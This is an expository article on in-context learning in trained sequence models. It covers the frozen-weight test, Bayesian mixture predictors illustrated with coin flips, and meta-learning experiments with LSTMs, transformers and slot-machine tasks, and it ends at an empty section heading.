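# Learning Algorithms That Emerge Inside Trained Sequence Models

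## What does it mean to learn without changing weights?

In-context learning occurs when a trained neural network improves at a task as more of that task appears in its input, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. It occurs in small networks that researchers train for the purpose and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. The subject belongs to meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. The central question about in-context learning is whether the network runs a learning algorithm that emerged from training, or only recognizes a task it already knows.

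Suppose a model reads "2 → 6, 5 → 15, 4 →" and continues with 12. In a new session, the same model reads "2 → 10, 5 → 25, 4 →" and continues with 20. The weights and the final input, 4, are the same in both sessions, and only the earlier text differs.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a fixed function, and repeats this over many layers. The values it computes along the way are called activations. The network keeps its weights from one input to the next but computes new activations for each input.

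Training usually means gradient descent. The training program runs the network on an example and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing it. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

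θ ← θ − α∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the loss and α for the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight, θ = 0.5, and multiplies its input by it. For the input 2 it outputs 1. If the right answer is 3 and J is the squared error, then J = 4. The slope of J with respect to θ is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8, so a step with α = 0.1 moves θ to 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The output becomes 2.6 and J drops to 0.16. Training a large model follows the same procedure with billions of weights.

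Retaining information in this way is called in-weights learning. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) contrasts it with in-context learning, which uses information given only in the input. A language model draws on its weights to name the capital of France, but on its context to apply a secret code that the user explained ten lines earlier.

### What a network carries forward

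To adapt within a sequence, a model must use information from earlier items when it processes later ones. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it recomputes at every step from the old state and the new item. The list's length is fixed, so a state of 500 numbers is still 500 numbers after ten words or ten thousand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this caused problems in early machine translation. One recurrent network had to compress a whole sentence into a single list for another to translate, and quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer.

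Attention removes this bottleneck by giving the network direct access to every earlier position. From the activations at each position, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information to look for, the key describes the information at a position, and the value holds the content to pass on. The network compares the current query with all the keys, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. A transformer stacks many attention layers, each with a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Most language models are transformers that use only the current and earlier positions and are first trained to predict the next word. Since such a model continues whatever text it receives, a user can write a few solved examples, add an unsolved one, and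 read the answer in the model's continuation.

Recurrent networks and transformers differ greatly in how much they can remember. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, describe a network's state as the bottleneck a sequence must pass through before it can affect a prediction. In a recurrent network this is the hidden state, while in a transformer it grows in proportion to the size of the keys and values, the number of layers and the length of the sequence. In ordinary training, the weights serve as the state because they hold everything learned so far.

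The concept of in-context learning is not specific to transformers, although most of the theory concerns them. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any model that adapts to a given context, whatever its architecture or training objective.

### The outer and inner loops

In the outer loop, training slowly changes the network's weights over many sequences. In the faster inner loop, the network processes a single sequence, and its activations change from item to item. In *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis on learned learning algorithms, Kirsch (2025) describes the weights as encoding the learning algorithm and the activations as holding what it has learned. Resetting the state at the end of a sequence erases what the network learned from it but leaves the learning algorithm intact.

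Sometimes researchers design the outer loop to produce learning without weight changes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) builds on an approach in which a recurrent network is trained on a series of related tasks by ordinary backpropagation, then improves at new ones with its weights fixed. The paper lists precedents back to 1990. Language models acquired this ability without being designed for it. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces the two-loop description of language models to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose outer loop was standard gradient training.

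In either case the feedback has to be part of the input. A network that must learn an arbitrary labelling needs the correct labels along with the pictures, and a game-playing network needs its rewards. Without this feedback, the network can't learn the rule, however long the sequence is.

Some forms of meta-learning still change weights for each new task. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) learns starting weights that gradient descent, a human-designed algorithm, can adapt to a new task in a few steps. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) instead learned the update rule itself. One network defines the loss that other networks use to adjust their weights, and the resulting rule can train new agents in environments that were not used to discover it.

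### A definition and a test

Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm by its behaviour. They consider functions that take a set of examples and a query, and return a prediction:

({(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, x′) ↦ y′

Each x is an input, each y is its correct output, x′ is the query, and y′ is the prediction. A function that predicts y′ from the examples and x′ counts as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as it gets more examples. This excludes functions that ignore the examples, even accurate ones.

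This definition doesn't mention weights, and some very old methods satisfy it without having any. The nearest-neighbour method stores its examples and answers a query by averaging the outputs of the stored items most similar to it. Thrun used it in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* to tell pictures of a shoe from pictures of sunglasses. It was right 60.4% of the time after one image of each, and 81.0% of the time after 20 training examples. An in-context learner is unusual because training also produced its procedure for using the examples. The definition doesn't specify that procedure, and not everyone accepts improvement alone as proof of a learning algorithm.

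The frozen-weight test applies this definition. The experimenter finishes training, stops all weight updates, picks a task, and plots the network's accuracy against the number of examples in its context, such as zero, one, five, and fifty. Averaging over many tasks and queries reduces noise, and using a fresh context for each run keeps earlier runs from affecting later ones. If accuracy rises with more examples, the network is using the context, because its weights haven't changed. If accuracy stays flat at 95%, the network knows the task but shows no sign of learning within the sequence. It also helps to repeat the run with the example labels shuffled. If accuracy rises just as much, the network was getting something other than the input-output rule from the examples, such as the format of the answers.

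There is a complication about what "unchanged" means. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a transformer block reading a context computes the same thing as a block without the context whose feed-forward weights have received a small correction. The core of the argument fits in a line. Let a be what attention passes on for the query alone, and a + d what it passes on once the context is there. If W is the weight matrix that comes next, then

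W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The context has the same effect as a temporary change to W, though the stored W does not change. The distinction between activations and weights therefore depends partly on how one describes the computation. This equivalence does not show that the network is learning, because the algebra holds for any context that shifts the attention output, including a useless one. The correction also depends on a, and therefore on the query, so the network could not keep and reuse it as a set of updated weights.

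### Three senses of "learning to learn"

The phrase is older than language models, and people use it for at least three different abilities.

In the sense that goes back to Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998), a system learns to learn if, on average, it improves faster on each new task than it did on earlier ones. The shoe and the sunglasses come from an experiment in which Thrun gave some methods 100 images of each of five other objects, including a hammer and a hat, before they had to tell the two targets apart from a single image of each. Three of the four methods that could use the earlier images scored about 75%, and the fourth scored only 62%. Methods without them scored about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The advantage was smaller with 20 training examples, when plain backpropagation reached 88.4% and the best method with earlier experience reached 90.8%. This definition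 allows the weights to change throughout. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that a network trained on ten tasks in succession needed less training for the later ones, and all of that training was ordinary weight adjustment.

Learning to learn can also mean adapting within a single sequence, which is what the frozen-weight test measures. A network may do this very well, but only on a narrow range of tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* explains that a recurrent network acquires a learning procedure fitted to the structure of its training tasks, and that this bias makes it learn quickly on new tasks from the same family.

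In the most demanding sense, the network must also adapt within the sequence to kinds of task unlike those in its training. Gradient descent is the benchmark, since the same few lines of code can train a network on handwriting, clothing or photographs. Kirsch and colleagues accordingly require learning to carry over between entirely different datasets, for example from handwritten digits to pictures of clothes, and call a learner that does this general-purpose.

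### Four kinds of trained model

Kirsch and colleagues distinguish these abilities by sorting trained models along two dimensions. The first is learning, or how much a model's predictions improve with examples in the context. The second is generalisation, or how well the model does on tasks it never met in training. The combinations give four categories: task memorisation, task identification, zero-shot generalisation and general-purpose learning.

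This example uses four hypothetical models and invented accuracies. Each model labels pictures with one of ten digits, so guessing scores 10%. For three of the models, a task is a set of ten symbols whose pixels are jumbled in some fixed way and whose digit labels are assigned arbitrarily. The zero-shot model's tasks are easier because they differ only in handwriting, and the right label is always the digit in the picture.

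| Model | Training task, 0 examples | Training task, 50 examples | New task, 0 examples | New task, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Task identification | 30% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Zero-shot generalisation | 93% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| General-purpose learning | 10% | 80% | 10% | 75% |

The memorising model recognises the jumbling from the query picture alone and looks up an answer stored in its weights, so examples don't help it. For the identifying model, a single picture is consistent with several training tasks. Fifty examples are enough to determine which one it is, and the model then uses its stored answers for that task. Neither model has a stored answer for a new task. The zero-shot model can classify unfamiliar handwriting without examples because the rule never varies. If the new task had used an arbitrary code, no model could have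 exceeded 10% accuracy before the first example. Only the general-purpose learner can learn a new code from the examples.

It is also the worst of the four on training tasks. After fifty examples it scores 80% and the identifying model scores 95%, and both scores have risen with the weights frozen. A tester who used only familiar tasks would conclude that both models learn, and that the identifying one learns better. Improvement with frozen weights is therefore weak evidence of general learning unless the task is new to the model. Such tasks are easy to create by jumbling pixels, but much harder to find for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

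Real models may not fit into a single row. Kirsch and colleagues treat both dimensions as matters of degree, and in their experiments transformers moved from memorisation through identification to general learning as the number of training tasks rose. A model might learn any new code for jumbled digits and still fail on photographs. Whether it belongs in the second row or the fourth then depends on how different the test tasks are from the training tasks.

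## Why would predicting sequences produce a learner?

The frozen-weight test can show that a trained network improves as it reads, but not why ordinary training would produce such a network. Training can do so for two reasons. A network with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure, and when sequences come from many different tasks, the predictor with the lowest average loss learns from what it has read.

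### Fixed weights can implement learning

Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that adjust weights. Their theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time, and they demonstrated it by converting a backpropagation network into a fixed-weight system.

The trick is to store whatever the learning algorithm changes as an activation. In the earlier example of gradient descent, a network had a single weight of 0.5, and one training step on the input 2 and the right answer 3 moved it to 1.3. A recurrent network can hold the same number in its hidden state, call it s, and recompute it whenever an input x arrives with its correct answer y:

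s ← s + 0.2 × x × (y − s × x)

Starting from s = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 × (3 − 1) = 1.3, as before. The rule is a fixed function of three numbers, so a network with enough units can approximate it using weights that never change. Another part of the network multiplies s by the next input to make a prediction. The network's predictions then improve as if someone were training it.

Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, made the more general point that a learning algorithm is equivalent to a dynamical system (a set of equations describing how quantities change over time) with fixed coefficients. They concluded that a system can learn without changing any of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that understanding a biological network may therefore require measuring fixed parameters spread throughout it.

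The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist. Cotter and Conwell constructed theirs from a learning algorithm they already had. Training usually starts from random weights, and with most weights a network learns nothing from its context. We should expect training to produce a learner only if learning from the context lowers the loss.

### The best predictor is a mixture of tasks

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why predicting sequences produces a learner. Each training sequence comes from a task τ, such as a coin with a particular bias or a secret code, drawn at random with probability P(τ). The task generates the items x₁, x₂ and so on, and the network assigns probabilities to the possible values of each item after reading the earlier ones. The network never receives τ. After each sequence, the training program resets the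 network's memory and draws a new task.

The usual loss for such predictions is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the item that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits, and a probability close to 1 gives almost no loss. The losses over a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of q(x₁…xₙ), the probability that the network assigns to the whole sequence.

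Log loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting 70% costs 0.88 bits per flip. Predicting 50% costs 1 bit, and predicting 90% costs 1.10 bits, because the occasional tail is so expensive. The same principle applies to whole sequences. Across all of training, a sequence occurs with frequency

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ P(τ) P(x₁…xₙ | τ)

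where the sum runs over all tasks. This is a mixture: it averages the tasks' own probabilities for the sequence, weighted by how common each task is. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write the extra cost of using any other predictor q as

average loss of q − average loss of ξ = D(ξ ‖ q) ≥ 0

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The mixture therefore has the lowest possible average loss among predictors that do not receive τ.

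To see how the mixture predicts the next item, divide its probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the shorter one:

ξ(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) = ξ(x₁…xₙ₊₁) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ P(τ | x₁…xₙ) P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ, τ)

where P(τ | x₁…xₙ) = P(τ) P(x₁…xₙ | τ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)

The last line is Bayes' rule, which turns a task's prior (its probability before any data) into its posterior (its probability given the data so far). The rule shifts weight toward tasks that made the observed items more likely. The mixture's prediction is the average of all the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. A network that minimises the loss must output these predictions, so it behaves as if it were updating beliefs about which task it faces.

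Training never computes a posterior. For many sets of tasks, the sum over τ is too large to calculate, but it is easy to draw tasks and generate sequences from them. Ortega and colleagues describe this kind of training as turning a hard probabilistic inference problem into a regression problem, in which the network only has to fit examples. The heavy computation happens during training, and afterwards each prediction takes one pass through the network.

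The result is about the network's outputs. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove a version for input-output tasks in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They stress that it holds for every architecture, because it identifies the best function regardless of which networks can compute it. The probabilities express uncertainty about the task, not about the network's own weights.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue on similar grounds that successful next-token training makes in-context learning mathematically inevitable. If the statistics of the source do not drift over time, the lowest achievable average loss can't rise as the context grows, but it doesn't have to fall. A model trained on one coin of fixed bias has nothing to learn from earlier flips, so its loss stays flat. In another of their sources, which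 never produces two 1s in a row, a single item of context brings the loss to its minimum. The loss keeps falling over a long context only when the model has something to infer gradually, such as which of many coins produced the flips.

### One rule, two bags of coins

Coin flips make the mixture easy to calculate. Suppose the task is a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The flips so far are heads, heads, tails, heads. Averaging over all biases with their posterior weights gives a formula that Laplace found in the eighteenth century:

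P(heads next) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. With three heads and one tail, the answer is 4/6, or about 0.67. The predictor is estimating a quantity, and its estimate gets closer to the coin's true bias as the flips accumulate.

Now suppose the training data contain only coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. The 0.8 coin produces the observed flips with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0064), or about 0.94. The prediction for heads is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. This predictor is doing task identification, which means it infers which of two known coins produced the flips and uses that coin's stored bias.

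| Flips so far | Best prediction for heads, any bias equally likely | Best prediction for heads, only 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| HH | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| HHT | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| HHTH | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Both columns come from the same rule, and both predictors improve with more flips on the coins they were trained for. Their predictions are almost the same for the first two flips, but differ when the flips resemble neither of the two known coins. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the estimating predictor gives a probability of heads close to 0.6, while the identifying predictor assigns almost all its probability to a bias of 0.8. The range of tasks in the training data, rather than the derivation, therefore determines whether the result is task learning or task identification.

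Training on other tasks can also make a predictor worse on a particular one. With the uniform prior, the prediction before any flips is 1/2, which is correct for a fair coin. After one flip, the predictor assigns probability 2/3 to whichever side came up, and its expected loss on the fair coin rises from 1 bit to 1.08 bits. The loss reaches about 1.10 bits after the second flip and then slowly falls. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sets of coins with evenly spaced biases and found this initial rise, in line with their calculations. Averaged over all the coins, the loss only falls. With very many coins, the excess of this average over the minimum is inversely proportional to the number of flips.

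In this account, the weights fix the prior and the context can only update it. Genewein and colleagues tested a consequence on a small transformer and an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and discards. They trained both networks on flips of coins with uniformly random bias and froze the weights. Then they searched for a prefix, a short input placed before the flips, that would adapt the networks to a narrower set of coins. A prefix of six tuned vectors made both networks optimal for a single coin of bias 0.2. No prefix made them optimal for an equal mix of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, even when it was lengthened to 25 vectors, but retraining all the weights did. Bayes' rule explains why the prefixes failed, because flips turn a uniform prior into a posterior with a single peak and the mix of coins needs two. The rule strictly covers only prefixes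 made of real flips, while these vectors were arbitrary numbers, so the experiment suggests that the limit extends somewhat further than the theory guarantees.

The researchers also tried tuned prefixes on networks with random, untrained weights. The transformer came close to the best possible predictions for random coins, although its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 flips used for tuning. The LSTM hardly improved. Fixed weights that support some adaptive prediction may therefore not be rare, at least in transformers.

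### What the memory has to hold

If two histories leave a recurrent network in the same hidden state, it will make the same predictions after both as long as the later inputs are the same. To match the mixture, the network therefore needs separate states for any two histories that call for different predictions, either immediately or later in the sequence. This means its state must be a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to predicting the rest of the sequence.

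With the uniform prior, the network can make the best prediction if it stores the number of heads and the number of tails, because the order of the flips makes no difference. Storing only the current prediction is not enough. The best prediction is 1/2 both before any flips and after one head and one tail, but if the next flip is heads, it should rise to 2/3 in the first case and only to 3/5 in the second. With only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the network could store just the difference between the two counts, because each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four.

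By this reasoning, the memory states of a network trained on coins of any bias should form a lattice, with one point for each pair of head and tail counts. Each head should move the state one step in one direction, and each tail one step in another. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 memory cells to predict flips of random coins, and its memory states formed this lattice when projected onto a plane. Genewein and colleagues found the same information in different coordinates. In both their LSTM and their transformer, one main direction of variation in the activations followed the number of flips, and another followed the ratio of heads to tails.

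*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten required predictions, and four required repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained LSTMs behaved almost identically to the optimal solutions. To compare the internal workings, the researchers trained another network to translate the LSTM's states into those of the optimal predictor, and the translated states gave the same outputs. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the LSTM keeps distinctions that the optimal predictor drops. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts but may lead to different LSTM states, since the loss doesn't penalize a network for storing more than it needs.

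Finding a sufficient statistic in a network's memory is weak evidence of learning. On the slot-machine tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could translate the states of untrained LSTMs about as well as those of trained ones. A large random recurrent network tends to give each history its own state, which preserves all the information without using it. The near-identical behaviour of the trained networks is stronger evidence.

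Transformers can look back at the entire context, so they have less need to compress it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found posteriors in transformer activations. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The best predictor has to track the posterior, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Each set of probabilities can be plotted as a point. For one source with three hidden states, the points form a fractal, and a linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the pairing between activations and points, the fractal disappeared.

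They also studied a source in which different posteriors often imply the same next symbol. Distances between the transformer's activations closely tracked distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only loosely tracked distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept information about later symbols, although its training loss scored only the next one at each position. The researchers recovered this information only after combining several layers, because it was spread across them.

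### Learning from a single stream

The derivation so far relies on a training program that draws a task, generates a sequence and resets the memory. Ordinary data are often not divided this way. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network trained on one long stream can still become a learner, and call this spontaneous meta-learning.

Suppose that the network's memory and the source of the stream each have a finite number of possible states. If the stream is long enough, the memory must eventually return to an earlier state, m. From m onwards, the network responds to the same inputs in the same way on every visit, but the source may be in a different hidden state each time. The stretches of the stream that begin at m therefore amount to separate training sequences. They all start from the same memory state, as they would after a reset, and the source's hidden state takes the place of the task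 τ.

Training on the stream reduces the average loss over all these stretches. The best predictions after m come from starting with how often the source is in each hidden state on visits to m, then updating those frequencies by Bayes' rule as new items arrive. This follows from the same derivation as before.

Suppose a stream of coin flips switches every thousand flips between a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and one with a 0.8 chance, and the switches are unmarked. A network's memory is a counter that goes up with each head, goes down with each tail, and stops at 5 and −5. When the counter is at 0, the two coins are about equally likely to be in use, so the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads. At 3, the 0.8 coin is far more likely, so the prediction should be close to 0.8. A network that adjusts its predictions in this way is identifying coins, even though the data contains no labels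 for them.

The argument assumes finite sets of states and an optimiser effective enough to find the low-loss solution. Real networks compute with finely graded numbers and may never return to exactly the same state, so the division into stretches is an approximation for them. The source's hidden state must also vary between visits to m, so that there is something left to infer. If it were the same on every visit, a fixed response to the items that followed would work just as well.

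Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer on a miniature version of text with unlabelled tasks. Half of the sequences mentioned Mr. Wonka and the other half Mr. Dursley, with filler words between mentions. After one mention of a name, the trained model predicted the same name with high confidence after the next "Mr." Telling the two kinds of text apart was part of predicting the next word. During training, the loss showed the bump that earlier research had linked to the formation of induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. Genewein and colleagues describe the training of large language models as implicit meta-learning of this kind, on an unknown and much richer mixture of sources. Researchers dispute how well the Bayesian account fits those models.

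### Where the derivation can fail

The derivation identifies the best predictor, but a given network may not be able to represent it. A memory with only 100 distinguishable states cannot represent all 231 pairs of counts that can arise in up to 20 coin flips. Architecture can also impose limits. Exact updating for a hidden Markov model is sequential because each posterior depends on the previous one, whereas attention processes many positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models carry out a parallel, partial form of Bayesian updating. The researchers had to modify the optimal equations to account for the constraints of attention before they could predict the patterns in the activations.

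Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures on tasks with known optimal predictions. One task revealed a secret one-to-one code on 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The optimal predictor divides its probability evenly among the symbols not yet used as answers, so it only needs to store which symbols have been used. The uncertainty in an LSTM's predictions was within 0.009 bits of the optimum on average, almost as close as a transformer's. With hidden Markov models, the LSTM's error was 0.411 bits and the transformer's was 0.049. Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose updates depend more flexibly on the input, did best with 0.024. When asked to recall the partner of a given item from 16 pairs, the transformer was always right and the LSTM did no better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these gaps to the architectures, but they used only one training procedure for each, so the results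 don't fully settle whether an LSTM of that size cannot represent the solution or its training failed to find it.

Training can also stop short of an optimum that seems reachable. In the experiments in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), each sequence revealed a code on 16 symbols. Half of the codes shifted every symbol by the same number of places, and the rest were arbitrary one-to-one codes. Three pairs that fit the same shift should raise the probability of a shift code from 50% to 99.5%. When the symbols were numbers whose meanings stayed constant, a transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the optimal uncertainty on average, and one with 152 million came within 0.005 bits.

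The researchers then renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied the new order in a header. The header contains everything needed to detect a shift, so the optimal predictor does as well as before, but the transformers did not. Their error was 1.28 bits with 2.8 million weights and 1.17 bits with 316 million. In a model with 25 million weights, the error stayed flat through 500,000 training steps. Yet a transformer trained only to translate the renamed symbols back into numbers reached perfect accuracy within 1,500 steps, and transformers had already learned to detect shifts between numbers. Gradient descent could learn these tasks separately but did not combine them. A model that had to translate a symbol and also apply a shift reached 18.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 6.25%.

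When the structured codes swapped symbols in pairs, so that applying a code twice gives back the original symbol, the 2.8-million-weight transformer came within 0.01 bits of the optimum even with new names in every sequence. Renaming alone was therefore not an obstacle. Detecting a swap only requires matching a symbol with an earlier one, which attention does easily. How close training comes to the Bayesian optimum therefore depends on the computation the optimum requires, and a larger network does not necessarily come closer.

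Even a network that reaches the optimum may predict poorly outside the training distribution. The identifying predictor in the coin example is perfectly Bayesian for coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. Given a long series of flips from a coin of bias 0.6, it settles on 0.8 and loses about 1.12 bits per flip, while predicting 50% every time would lose 1 bit. More flips don't correct the error, because its prior gives a bias of 0.6 zero probability. One response is to widen the training distribution, and Genewein and colleagues cite work that took this as far as training networks on the outputs of short random programs.

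The training loss does not constrain a model's predictions on kinds of input that never appear in training, such as longer sequences. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on 20-step sequences from hidden Markov models and measured an average error of 0.000075 bits at that length. At 50 steps, the error rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small. A second version, without attention in its top two layers, had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps and 1.79 bits at 50. Both networks were close to optimal at the training length, but only the first had learned a procedure that kept working on longer sequences.

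## What did networks trained on many related tasks learn to do?

Cotter and Conwell supplied the learning algorithms that their fixed-weight networks carried out. In 1999, they and Younger built more recurrent networks of this kind, which learned simple functions. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell instead used training to find the algorithm. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a very inefficient learning machine, so ordinary gradient descent could improve it.

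### Feeding in the previous answer

If each correct answer arrived together with its question, the network could simply copy it. Younger and his co-authors therefore delayed every answer by one step. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) sets out the same arrangement for an LSTM that learns to fit functions to numbers:

(x₁, 0) → ŷ₁, (x₂, y₁) → ŷ₂, (x₃, y₂) → ŷ₃, …

At each step the network receives a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and it outputs a prediction ŷ. The first answer, y₁, arrives with x₂, so the network has to keep x₁ in memory to pair it with y₁. Each training sequence uses a different function, so the weights cannot store the answers.

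Younger and colleagues tried this on three families of functions. The first contained all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. After training, an LSTM needed about ten examples to learn whichever function came next. That is close to the best possible, since it takes 8.3 random examples on average to see all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The second family contained the functions that a single artificial neuron with two inputs can compute, and the LSTM needed about ten examples in one version of the experiment and 50 in another.

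The third family was harder:

y = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + f

The six coefficients were random values between −1 and 1. The LSTM needed 30 to 35 examples to learn a new function, but six exact examples are generally enough to solve for six coefficients, so its learned procedure was far from the most efficient one. Training took 25,000 passes through the training data.

The researchers also looked at the LSTM's memory cells. For the Boolean functions, the cells held a four-digit binary code, which is just enough to number 16 functions. All 16 had appeared in training, so the network was identifying which task it had been given. For the single-neuron functions, the cells held three continuous values, matching the three numbers that define such a function. For the quadratic functions, one signal shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. The researchers believed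 the network used this signal to make larger corrections early in the sequence. A running average behaves similarly, since the tenth item shifts it by a tenth of the difference between that item and the current average.

None of the other recurrent networks they tested succeeded fully. They attributed the LSTM's success to its gates and to memory loops that keep a stored value from fading.

### Learning which slot machine pays

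In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a DeepMind team applied the same technique to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The network's input at each step included its previous action and the reward that followed. The agent sees the reward only for the action it chose, so it must sometimes try other actions to find out whether they bring larger rewards. This is called exploration, and the agent receives less reward whenever the other actions turn out worse.

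The simplest test was the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out. Each arm's chance was drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The team trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, drawing new chances and clearing the network's memory at the start of every episode. They then set the learning rate to zero, ran the network on 300 new episodes, and measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the better arm. If the arms pay 80% and 50% of the time, ten pulls of the worse arm add 3 to the regret.

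They compared the network with three algorithms that people had designed for this problem:

- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its posterior, then pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average payout, larger for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that combines its expected payout with the value of learning more about it, and the player pulls the arm with the highest score.

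The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is the Bayes-optimal method when play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less. When the team removed the reward from the network's input and retrained it, the network did no better than chance. Its improvement within an episode therefore depended on feedback, which is consistent with the network learning which arm gave more reward.

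Two features of the comparison favoured the network. The reported result averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so it shows what training can produce rather than a typical result. The team did choose those five using separate episodes from the ones it reported. The network was also trained for games of exactly 100 pulls, whereas most published bandit algorithms are designed to perform well in the long run.

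### A learner fitted to its training tasks

The team then linked the two arms so that their payout rates added up to 100%. If one arm pays 90% of the time, the other pays 10%, so every pull gives information about both. Standard Thompson sampling and UCB don't use this link. Networks trained on linked arms used it and performed about as well as the Gittins index, while a network trained on independent arms did worse on the same problems.

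Training on any of the linked sets hurt performance when the arms were independent, reversing the advantage. For example, a learner that assumes the two arms' payout rates add up to 100% could go wrong if the arms are independent and pay 30% and 20% of the time. It would infer from the first arm's poor results that the second pays 70%, and from the second arm's results that the first pays 80%, so it may keep switching between them.

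The learned procedures worked somewhat beyond their training tasks. Networks trained only on arms that gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time did at least as well on the harder pair of 40% and 60% as networks trained on that pair. They also did well when the two rates could be any values that added up to one. Networks trained on the hardest pair generalised poorly, perhaps because the problem is so hard that they relied more on their prior.

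Another experiment tested whether a network would give up reward to gain information. Of 11 arms, one gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. Each episode lasted five pulls. Pulling the informative arm first and then the best arm four times yields an average total reward of 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until finding the best one. The trained network used the first strategy. Thompson sampling searched through the other arms, even with the correct prior.

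Networks also adjusted how fast they learned. Payout rates changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and only the rewards indicated which kind of episode it was. The team fitted the network's choices with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model from animal psychology in which each outcome moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the error. The fit was better when that fraction could differ between episodes. The fitted fraction was higher when payouts changed quickly, which makes sense because old results become outdated sooner. The outer loop's learning rate was zero during the test, so it could not have caused this difference.

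### Behaviour that looks like planning

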